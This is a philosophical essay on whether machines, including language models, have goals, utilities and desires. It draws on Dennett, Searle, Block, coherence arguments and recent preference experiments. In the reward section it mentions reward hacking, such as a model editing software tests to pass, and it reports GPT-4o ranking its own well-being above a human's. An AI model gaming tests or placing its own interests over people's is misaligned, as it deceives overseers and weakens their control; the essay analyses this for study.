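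*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several designs that could lead a chess program to bring its queen out early. One program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first and moves the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its designer had the later stages of the game in mind and made the score depend heavily on aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program moves the queen too soon. Another program tries to control the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that bringing out the queen is then the opponent's goal.

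Cummins also considered a program that does contain an instruction to move the queen early. The program carries out the instruction but has no representation of it that it could reason from or revise in light of evidence. He therefore attributed the belief that the queen should come out early to the programmer and denied that the program held it, just as a rubber band has no belief about stretching when pulled.

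The designer's remark predicts all these programs equally well against strong opponents, but they behave differently when circumstances change. The program with poor tactics may not bring its queen out early against a beginner who doesn't exploit them. Reducing the weight on aggression would stop the program that searches its pieces in order from bringing its queen out early, but wouldn't change the one with the explicit instruction. Getting the queen out early is also a weak example of a behavioural goal. A system with that goal would move its own pawns when they blocked the queen, and none of Cummins's programs needs to do that. Checkmate is a much better example, because a chess program does work round obstacles to it.

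People can also make the opposite mistake and mistake a word in the code for a goal. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned researchers against naming a procedure "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND" and supposing that this explained something. He called such labels wishful mnemonics, and Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* adds "BELIEVE" and "KNOW" to the examples. McDermott suggested calling the procedure "G0034" instead, to see whether anybody could still be convinced that it understood. He also criticized the name General Problem Solver, which he thought had caused needless excitement, and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

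Dennett's method passes McDermott's test because renaming every procedure in a chess program changes none of its moves, so an opponent who assumes that the program aims at checkmate will predict them just as well. McDermott's warning applies more strongly to anyone who finds a variable called "GOAL" and reports that the program represents a goal without checking what the variable does.

### The objection that these goals are only "as if"

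Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a story by the philosopher John Searle, who asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the same three. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage but called the claim his favourite exaggeration about computers.

Searle distinguished having a desire from behaving as if one had it. People say that a dry lawn is thirsty without believing that the grass wants a drink, and he thought talk of a computer's goals was metaphorical in the same way. In his best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The replies could satisfy a Chinese speaker even though the person in the room understands none of them. Searle (1980) concluded in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program cannot by itself produce intentionality, the property that makes a belief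 or desire *about* something, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to have it. He later drew on this view to dismiss fears that machines might turn against people.

Dennett's 1971 definition largely avoids the objection, because it requires only predictive success. By 1991 he had gone further, arguing that human beliefs are real in the same way as centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it is indispensable for predicting how the object will fall. If he is right, human beliefs are not genuine in some further sense that would make a computer's beliefs only "as if".

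The lawn is a poor comparison for a strong chess computer. We can predict that a lawn will turn brown without water by calling it dry instead of thirsty, but we have no equally simple substitute for saying that the computer "aims at checkmate". Searle's objection is more convincing about felt desires, since accurate predictions of a machine's moves do not show that it feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject his link between understanding and consciousness may hold that a program could create understanding without consciousness. One can separate behavioural goals from felt desires in the same way.

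### The right behaviour from a lookup table

Ned Block, another philosopher, raised a problem that doesn't depend on any view about brains. In 1981 he imagined a machine for typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have somehow listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster because it only searches a list.

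Suppose somebody runs a strong chess program on every possible position and records its moves in a table. A machine that only looks up moves in the table will play exactly as the program does, so an observer who assumes that each machine aims at checkmate will predict both equally well. But only the program compares possible futures. If having a goal were just a matter of being successfully predicted in this way, that difference could not affect whether either machine has one.

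Such machines would be too large to build. A 1,000-word conversation with only ten sensible choices for each word would have $10^{1000}$ versions, whereas the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Block knew this and answered that his machine only had to be possible in principle. This is a fair answer when the target is a definition, which one imaginary counterexample can refute.

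The size of the table matters more for evidence about real machines. No machine anyone could build could hold an hour's varied conversation by looking up whole conversations, so a machine that holds one must be generating its replies somehow. Newell argued similarly that a table of an agent's knowledge, listing which action serves which goal in which situation, would have to be infinite, so the agent has to produce the entries as it needs them. Neither argument shows how a machine produces its answers, or that it represents a goal.

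The chess table has a behavioural goal, because it reaches checkmate from many positions despite its opponent's defences. It lacks a represented goal, at least while playing. Its moves make sense because the program that filled in the table chose each one by searching for checkmate. Block's argument therefore refutes the claim that behaviour settles every question about a system's goals, but it gives no reason to reject behavioural goals.

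### Whether the stance applies to everything

The intentional stance can also seem to ascribe beliefs and desires too freely. Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which fits the lectern's behaviour because it stays where it is. He answers that the claim gives nobody any predictive power they lacked before, and he developed this idea in *Real Patterns* using the theory of data compression.

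His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots forming alternate black and white bars, with some dots printed in the wrong colour. The *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot in turn, takes 900 bits. A shorter message could describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data beats the bit map:

$$L(\text{pattern}) + L(\text{exceptions}) < L(\text{bit map}),$$

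where $L$ is the length in bits. Suppose that describing the bars takes 100 bits and nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the message takes 100 + 90 = 190 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, which still leaves a small saving. With half of them wrong at random, the list takes as many bits as the bit map and the bars have effectively vanished.

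Assuming that a system has a goal can shorten the description of its behaviour. Recording which of thirty possible moves a chess computer made takes about 4.9 bits. If assuming that the computer aims at checkmate narrows the options to three, recording the move takes about 1.6 bits. This saves about 3.3 bits per move, or about 130 bits over forty moves. The observer also has to describe the goal and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it, but only once for any number of games.

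Taken literally, Dennett's test still admits the marble in the bowl, because "it heads for the bottom" is shorter than a list of the marble's positions. To exclude the marble, we have to compare the goal ascription with the best rival description as well as with the bit map. A few equations for gravity and friction predict how fast the marble will roll and how far it will climb the other side, and its supposed goal predicts neither. The lectern is easier to exclude, because "it stays put" predicts everything that the story about the civilised world does.

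For a chess computer, the physical description is more accurate but takes far more computation to use. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are enough to build a computer that plays chess. A self-reproducing computer would need about $10^{13}$ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across. Someone could predict its chess moves by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or with much less computation by working out a good move for White.

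A being with unlimited computing power could use the first method and would never need to mention checkmate. Dennett still holds that the computer's goal does not exist only because human observers are slow, since a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". On this point he is closer to Newell than Newell's criticism suggests.

Unlike Newell, Dennett allows that two incompatible patterns can be equally real. He imagines Brown and Jones, who ascribe different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Both predict her behavior well over many years, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. Dennett says there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real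 beliefs.

This is hard to accept when the disputed case is the one that matters most. Dennett grants that studying the details closely enough might have predicted Ella's death, but says this would mean giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. The chance of a more accurate prediction is a good reason to switch when a wrong one would be disastrous. Others have tried to make the test for patterns stricter. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, whose work Geometry Matters summarises, argues that the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less likely the pattern is to be real. His criterion would count against an ascription that its defender can maintain only by inventing special excuses.

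### Language models and the stance

The same dispute now extends to language models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that current systems can support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals, but find no strong evidence that the systems genuinely possess the intentionality or forms of agency that people ascribe to them. They describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. That matches Dennett's 1971 paper, but in *Real Patterns* he treats reliable and compact prediction as itself evidence of something real. Calling the goals merely "as if" therefore requires some further standard of genuineness. The features that Freire, Nahon and colleagues consider relevant include generating goals independently and taking part in joint activities, but a machine could lack both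 and still have a behavioural goal.

Freire and colleagues are right that people ascribe goals too easily. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. The story summarizes the film, but the triangle would follow the same path even if a viewer put a finger in front of it. Users also credited ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, with understanding and empathy. ELIZA mostly picked out keywords and turned them into stock replies, so it would respond the same way to nonsense containing a keyword, which a sympathetic listener would not do. Dennett's standard excludes both cases because it requires predictions that hold up when circumstances change, however strong the impression of a mind.

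Language-model agents often meet that standard on particular tasks. If an agent's first attempt to repair a program fails, an observer who assumes it aims to make the software tests pass can predict that it will try something else. Choosing between similar goals is harder. "It wants working code" and "it wants the tests to pass" lead to the same predictions until the agent has a chance to edit the tests, much as Brown and Jones agreed about Ella on most days. Researchers have based statistical tests on the stance, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière has used it to interpret the AI agents behind a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

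Language models complicate goal ascription in a way chess computers don't, because the same model can write as a ruthless negotiator in one conversation and a patient mediator in the next. Freire and colleagues cite a proposal by Murray Shanahan and others to treat such dialogue as role-play. An ascribed goal may then predict the character's behavior very well during that conversation, but almost nothing about what the model will do under different instructions. To test whether a goal belongs to the model more generally, researchers have to vary the instructions as well as the obstacles.

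## What a utility function says about a system, and what it does not

A goal specifies one outcome, but many choices are between outcomes that are each partly good. For these, a *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome such that the system's choices maximise the expected number. Arguments about advanced AI often start from the claim that any sufficiently capable system will fit this description. In 2025 researchers fitted utility functions to language models and concluded that the models had value systems of their own. Whether a good fit is evidence that a system wants something depends on what has been proved mathematically.

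### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in 1947. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, such as an 80 per cent chance of reaching the airport early and a 20 per cent chance of missing the flight. They assumed that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
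- *Transitivity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N.
- *Independence*: if it prefers L to M, it still prefers L after somebody mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a function $u$ such that

$$L \succ M \iff \sum_o P_L(o)\,u(o) > \sum_o P_M(o)\,u(o),$$

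where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $P_L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under L.

An observer can find an agent's utilities by offering it gambles. The observer sets the utility of arriving early at 1 and of missing the flight at 0. If the agent is indifferent between arriving at the last minute and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of arriving early and a 30 per cent chance of missing the flight, arriving at the last minute has a utility of 0.7. The observer can then predict that the agent will prefer an even chance of arriving early or at the last minute, which has an expected utility of 0.85, to an 80 per cent chance of arriving early and a 20 per cent chance of missing the flight, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

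The theorem describes choices, not their causes. The observer worked out the utility numbers from the agent's choices. Multiplying them all by ten and adding five would predict the same choices, so the numbers don't measure the strength of a desire. A lookup table also has a utility function if its entries satisfy the axioms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, makes the same point about people in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If no other way of spending the money would save more lives, an observer can describe Robert as putting a consistent price on a life, even if Robert considers it taboo to think of one. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option that costs more than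 $600,000, and has no options in between. Any price between those two figures fits his decisions, and he need not have thought of any of them.

### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose a trading program prefers gold to silver, silver to copper and copper to gold, and will pay £1 for each swap to a metal it prefers. It starts with a bar of gold and £10. A dealer offers it copper for the gold, then silver for the copper, then gold for the silver. The program accepts all three swaps and ends with the same bar of gold and £7, and after two more rounds it has the gold and £1.

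A program that could look ahead would escape this dealer. It would know that if it swapped copper for silver, it would then swap the silver for gold, which it likes less than copper. So it would keep the copper and stop after one swap, having paid £1 for something it prefers. For this reason the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts an argument as a money pump only if the agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it faced. Philosophers have designed longer sequences of offers that work on agents with foresight too.

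Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to machines. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Violating the axioms leads to destructive or *dominated* behaviour. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.
2. Strong and general optimisation, such as training or self-improvement, removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
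3. If people can predict a violation, the better alternative is cheap to compute.
4. AI systems powerful enough to matter will have undergone such optimisation.
5. People will therefore be unable to predict any violation by such a system, and it will look to them like a utility maximiser.

The conclusion concerns only how the system will look to people, since the system may still violate the axioms in ways too complicated for them to notice. Yudkowsky gave the fourth step a probability of 75 per cent. He acknowledged that somebody might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and preventing it from improving itself.

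### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion predicts nothing by itself. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, he accepts that there are good arguments for maximising expected utility, but argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function, provided the function can rate whole histories of the world.

Consider a robot that twitches its arm once a second and does nothing else. Let $h$ be a complete history and $a_t$ the robot's action at second $t$. Define

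$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \text{twitch at every } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the robot always twitches, its expected utility is 1 whatever else happens. A single different action would reduce it to 0. The robot therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, and preferences based on $u$ satisfy all four axioms. The same construction works for any machine that follows a fixed rule, if we replace "twitch" with whatever action the rule gives at that point. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes the construction more simply, as a function that rates the history that actually occurred above every other.

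Even the trading program maximizes utility under this recipe, if we assign 1 to the history in which it pays £3 to get its own gold back and 0 to all others. It has lost something only if it cares about metal and money and not about the sequence of trades. Yudkowsky makes this kind of assumption explicit by stipulating that Robert cares only about saving lives. But the theorem does not establish what a system cares about, and we would need to find that out for an unfamiliar machine.

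Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Dennett's test of compression is one way to restore a connection. The twitching robot's utility function is no shorter than a description of its behaviour, because writing down the function means writing down the behaviour. A chess program's function can be very short, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and it helps to predict moves in millions of positions. This is a good reason to ascribe a goal to the chess program and not to the robot, but it comes from studying the two machines rather than from the theorem, which applies equally to both.

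Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. A system that has some preferences about outcomes but keeps frustrating them would do better by its own standards if it were more consistent, so there is some pressure on it to become so. This seems right for systems that already have such preferences, but the twitching robot has none, so the pressure doesn't affect it.

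### Preferences with gaps

Other critics deny that violating the axioms must lead to dominated behaviour. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, assumes the axioms and does not mention dominated strategies. Thornley thinks an agent can violate completeness without pursuing dominated strategies.

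Suppose somebody has no preference between a job in Paris at £50,000 and a job in Tokyo. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the Paris job if it paid £1,000 more. Often, they still have no preference. Someone with such a gap in their preferences seems open to exploitation. They could swap the Paris job for the Tokyo job, which they do not consider worse, and then swap the Tokyo job for the Paris job at £49,000, which they do not consider worse than Tokyo. They would end up with the original job at £1,000 a year less.

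Thornley's decision rule prevents this by forbidding any option that is worse than one already turned down. Having given up Paris at £50,000, the person must refuse Paris at £49,000 and stay in Tokyo. They still have no preference between Tokyo and the lower-paid Paris job, and could take either if they had not already turned down the higher salary.

A simpler rule, to swap only for something strictly better, also prevents the loss, but someone following it can miss a gain. Suppose only people who accept the Tokyo job later receive an offer of Paris at £51,000. Someone following the simpler rule would refuse Tokyo and never get the rise. Thornley's rule permits the same mistake, so the agent also has to look ahead and avoid any plan that is worse than another available plan.

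Critics have replied that an agent following Thornley's rule will look from outside as if its preferences were complete. The person who went to Tokyo and refused to return for less acts like someone who valued Tokyo at least as highly as the original Paris job. This reply may save Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is only about appearances. But it also means that an agent's choices can make its preferences look complete when they are not. Another critic challenged Thornley to describe an AI system that had gaps in its preferences but was powerful and useful and did not seem very dumb, and Thornley answered that he was working on it.

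Completeness is an important assumption. *On Money-Pump Arguments* notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence also presuppose it, and some proposals for AI systems that would not resist being switched off rely on incomplete preferences.

### Reward and utility

A utility function summarises the choices of a trained system, whereas reward is an input to the procedure that trains it. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers that something maximises. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people who confused them had wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning must produce systems that seek reward.

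One of the simplest training methods, REINFORCE, adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ after each action $a$ in situation $s$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a cleaning robot is as likely to pick up a sock as to leave it, and it happens to pick one up and earns a reward of 1. If the only parameter is the log-odds of picking up the sock and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.2 and the probability rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. The reward determines the size of the change, but the network does not receive it as an input. After thousands of such changes the robot picks up socks reliably, and it may do so without representing reward at all.

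Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. We could test the robot by switching off its reward for picking up socks and installing a button that delivers reward directly. A reward optimizer would press the button and leave the socks on the floor. If the robot never pressed such a button during training, no update would have made it more likely to press one.

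Turner later added a note that his argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's actions directly and don't teach it to predict their consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the opposing view of the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that learn to predict reward and plan the actions with the highest predicted reward, because predicted reward is then a goal represented in the system.

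Large language models are harder to classify. Their developers often use policy-gradient methods, but the models are also trained on a great deal of text about tests and graders, and on many tasks with different scoring rules. Working out what a grader will accept can raise scores on all of these tasks, so training may strengthen that habit more than any particular skill. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, is not proof that language models seek reward, though some critics of Turner cite it as such. A model that edits a software test may be trying to make the test pass, not to get the reward that used to follow a passed test. Researchers have begun to measure the difference between these two goals.

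*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states a system acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning. The two are easy to confuse because people act and learn at the same time. An AI system whose training has ended still acts but no longer learns. If training has left it with a habit of pleasing graders, the habit can persist after deployment, when the system no longer receives any reward for it.

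### Fitting utility functions to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented every pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

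The team fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the Thurstone model divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

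A utility function fitted the choices of more capable models better. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. They also valued a lottery closer to the average value of its outcomes than smaller models did. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The rankings changed little when the team translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

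The finding about human lives attracted the most attention. The team fitted the utility of $N$ lives from a given country as $a \ln N + b$, then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

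In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the unequal valuation of lives resulted from how the question was asked. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

Forced choice does not always create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues could detect indifference by averaging over both orders of the outcomes, which gave a probability of 50 per cent if a model answered "A" whichever outcome came first. They also acknowledged that GPT-4o might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. So the two groups agree on much of the behaviour but disagree about which answers reveal a value. I don't think either format has a better claim to reveal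 one. A neutral answer matters most when a real decision allows one, which it would not if a program had to send the only ambulance to one of two patients.

A different criticism is that a single utility function may not be enough to describe a system's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around one ranking, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings, with each answer following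 one of them, often predicted the choices better.

Their statistical test does not directly refute the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because it assumes that every item has the same kind of noise, whereas their model gives each outcome its own variance. But no choice of variances can produce a majority cycle like the one about the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average must win more than half the time. The results also varied between AI models. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five.

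Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when language models estimate what a person wants. If a model estimates that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, it should estimate that $4 would compensate them for swapping the mug for the pen. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function, which is evidence about their judgements of other people's preferences rather than about any preferences of their own.

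All these experiments asked models to choose between descriptions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short one more often if the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On the set of everyday questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, and removing these models weakened the correlation to −0.60. On a set of occupational tasks, the correlation without these models was only −0.25 and could easily have been chance.

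Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison assumes that it matters to the model which task it does, which the experiment was partly meant to find out. The choices are still better evidence than answers about kayaks, because they determine what the model does next.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utility functions to seven models, and the functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. Other language models, which could not see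 the promised outcome, judged pairs of entries written under instructions that differed in only one part.

| Difference in the instructions | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort, against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

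Promising the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to their writing. They were capable of better work, since urging them to make an effort improved it. They also did not simply ignore the promised outcomes, since harmful ones made the work worse. They may have doubted that a sponsor existed, but that would not easily explain why harmful outcomes had an effect. If the preferred outcomes had been behavioural goals, the models should have tried harder to write well when doing so would bring those outcomes about. The utility function predicted the models' choices between outcomes almost perfectly, but it did not predict how hard they would work for them.

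## What a desire is, and whether a program can have one

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and whether the language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested wanted the outcomes they chose depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, and feels an urge to if she can't. The thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back, and tea seems good to her. In people these effects usually occur together, so we rarely have to decide which of them makes Nora's state a desire, but a machine may have one without the others.

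### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration of how desires differ from beliefs. In *Intention* (1957) she described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say "butter" and the man has margarine in his basket, he should swap the margarine for butter, whereas the detective should correct his list. A belief is like the detective's list because it has to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list because the world has to match it. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

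A thermostat has states with both directions of fit, at least if the phrase describes causes and effects. Suppose the thermometer reads 17 degrees and the dial is set to 20. The reading changes to match the room, and the boiler heats the room to match the dial. Some philosophers understand direction of fit as what *ought* to match what, which may exclude the thermostat but raises the question of where a machine's "ought" would come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of agreement on this. An engineer who examines the machine can check only the causal version.

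### Wanting as a disposition to act

On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Michael Smith, its best-known defender, argued for it on the grounds that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. When Nora sees that her cup is empty, her belief that it is full tends to disappear, but her desire for a full cup persists and leads her to fill it. The theory therefore explains how beliefs and desires differ and why mentioning someone's desire explains what they did.

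The reference to belief is meant to exclude tics. Without it, anyone with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. But Dennis Stampe pointed out that it doesn't exclude enough. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and that belief may make her serve that way. She does what she believes will cause a double fault without wanting one. Some defenders of the theory answer that a desire must have the *function* of producing its outcome, as the heart has the function of pumping blood, and that a belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them.

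Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios is harder to answer. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* call him Radioman. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He isn't trying to hear anything, and he sees no value in the radio being on. He satisfies Smith's definition, yet his state seems more like a compulsion than a desire, and it gives him no reason to turn the radio on.

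Galen Strawson attacked the theory from the other side, by describing creatures that want things but cannot act. The Weather Watchers in his *Mental Reality* (1994) are intelligent beings, rooted to the surface of their planet, who perceive their surroundings and care a great deal about the weather. One of them may hope all morning that the clouds will clear, and feel delighted when they do. They have no muscles, and Strawson specifies that they also have no dispositions to behave, so a defender of the theory cannot reply that they would act if they had limbs.

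A defender of the action-based theory can say that the Weather Watchers only wish for sunshine, and that wishing is a different state from desiring. But people also seem to want things they cannot influence. An applicant may want a committee to decide in her favour even though she cannot affect its decision. Her state feels like her other desires and affects her mood and attention in the same way, so it would be odd to classify it separately just because she cannot act on it. Strawson's example therefore gives a good reason to think that a being can want something without being able to act on that desire. It doesn't help the case for machine desire, since the Weather Watchers have feelings, but it does mean that a test of behaviour could miss a desire.

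### Pleasure, goodness and reasons

Strawson concluded that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. His account explains why the Weather Watchers want sunshine and Radioman doesn't want the radio on. It also distinguishes wanting to visit a sick relative from visiting only out of duty.

The usual objection is that pleasure is an effect of desire. A football supporter enjoys hearing that her team has won *because* she wanted it to win. Her desire seems to explain her disposition to enjoy the news, so it cannot be that disposition. Some apparent desires also involve no pleasure. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give the example of Josh, who wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it. Strawson's supporters could ask whether Josh would really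 feel no satisfaction at finishing and no disappointment at dropping out.

Another family of theories starts from the fact that people are often motivated to do something just because they judge it good. On the simplest version, wanting to go to a meeting is believing that it would be good to go. David Lewis showed that this conflicts with standard decision theory if the strength of the desire has to equal the degree of belief. Suppose Ann thinks there is an even chance that going would be good and, independently, an even chance that she will go. She then learns that at least one of these is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, the one in which she stays at home and going would not have been good. Going would be good in two of the remaining three, so her degree of belief rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But decision theory measures how much she wants to go by how good she expects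 things to be *if she goes*. The news ruled out none of the cases in which she goes, so that figure is still 1/2.

Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's result by treating desire as an appearance of goodness rather than a belief. A stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight, and in the same way a third drink can seem good to someone who believes it would be bad. Rats are a problem for this version because they seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to them. If we loosen "appears good" until it covers rats, it may also cover a chess program that gives one position a higher score than another.

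T. M. Scanlon's theory explains desire in terms of reasons instead of goodness. Someone desires something when their attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Radioman's attention doesn't turn to any such considerations, which is why his state doesn't look like a desire. The difficulty is that desire directs attention to other things too. Someone who wants Ohio State to win a football game also notices people talking about the game, and their conversation is not a reason for Ohio State to win.

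### Wanting as a source of learning

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder connected desire with learning. On Schroeder's theory, wanting something means using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If a rat wants food, its brain registers that food has arrived and strengthens whatever the rat did to get it. The best argument for this theory comes from neuroscience. Schroeder holds that a single brain structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, causes the actions, pleasures and much of the attention that people associate with desire. He takes that structure's main output to be a learning signal, so he identifies desire with the learning and treats the structure's other effects as inessential.

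The standard counterexample to this theory is a creature that learns from representations of sunny days but has no feelings about the weather and does nothing to bring about sunshine. The theory implies that this creature wants sunny days, which many people find hard to accept. However, a theory based on how brains work doesn't have to match every intuition about imaginary creatures.

In the 1990s Dretske argued that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because intelligence must come from learning and nothing artificial can come from learning. The second claim looks odd now that engineers train most AI systems. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) considers which kinds of training give a system goals. He starts from Dretske's account of action, in which a bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system correlates with their presence.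 Butlin observes that AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, also satisfies this account. It learns to output "panda" because a pattern of its internal activity correlates with pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

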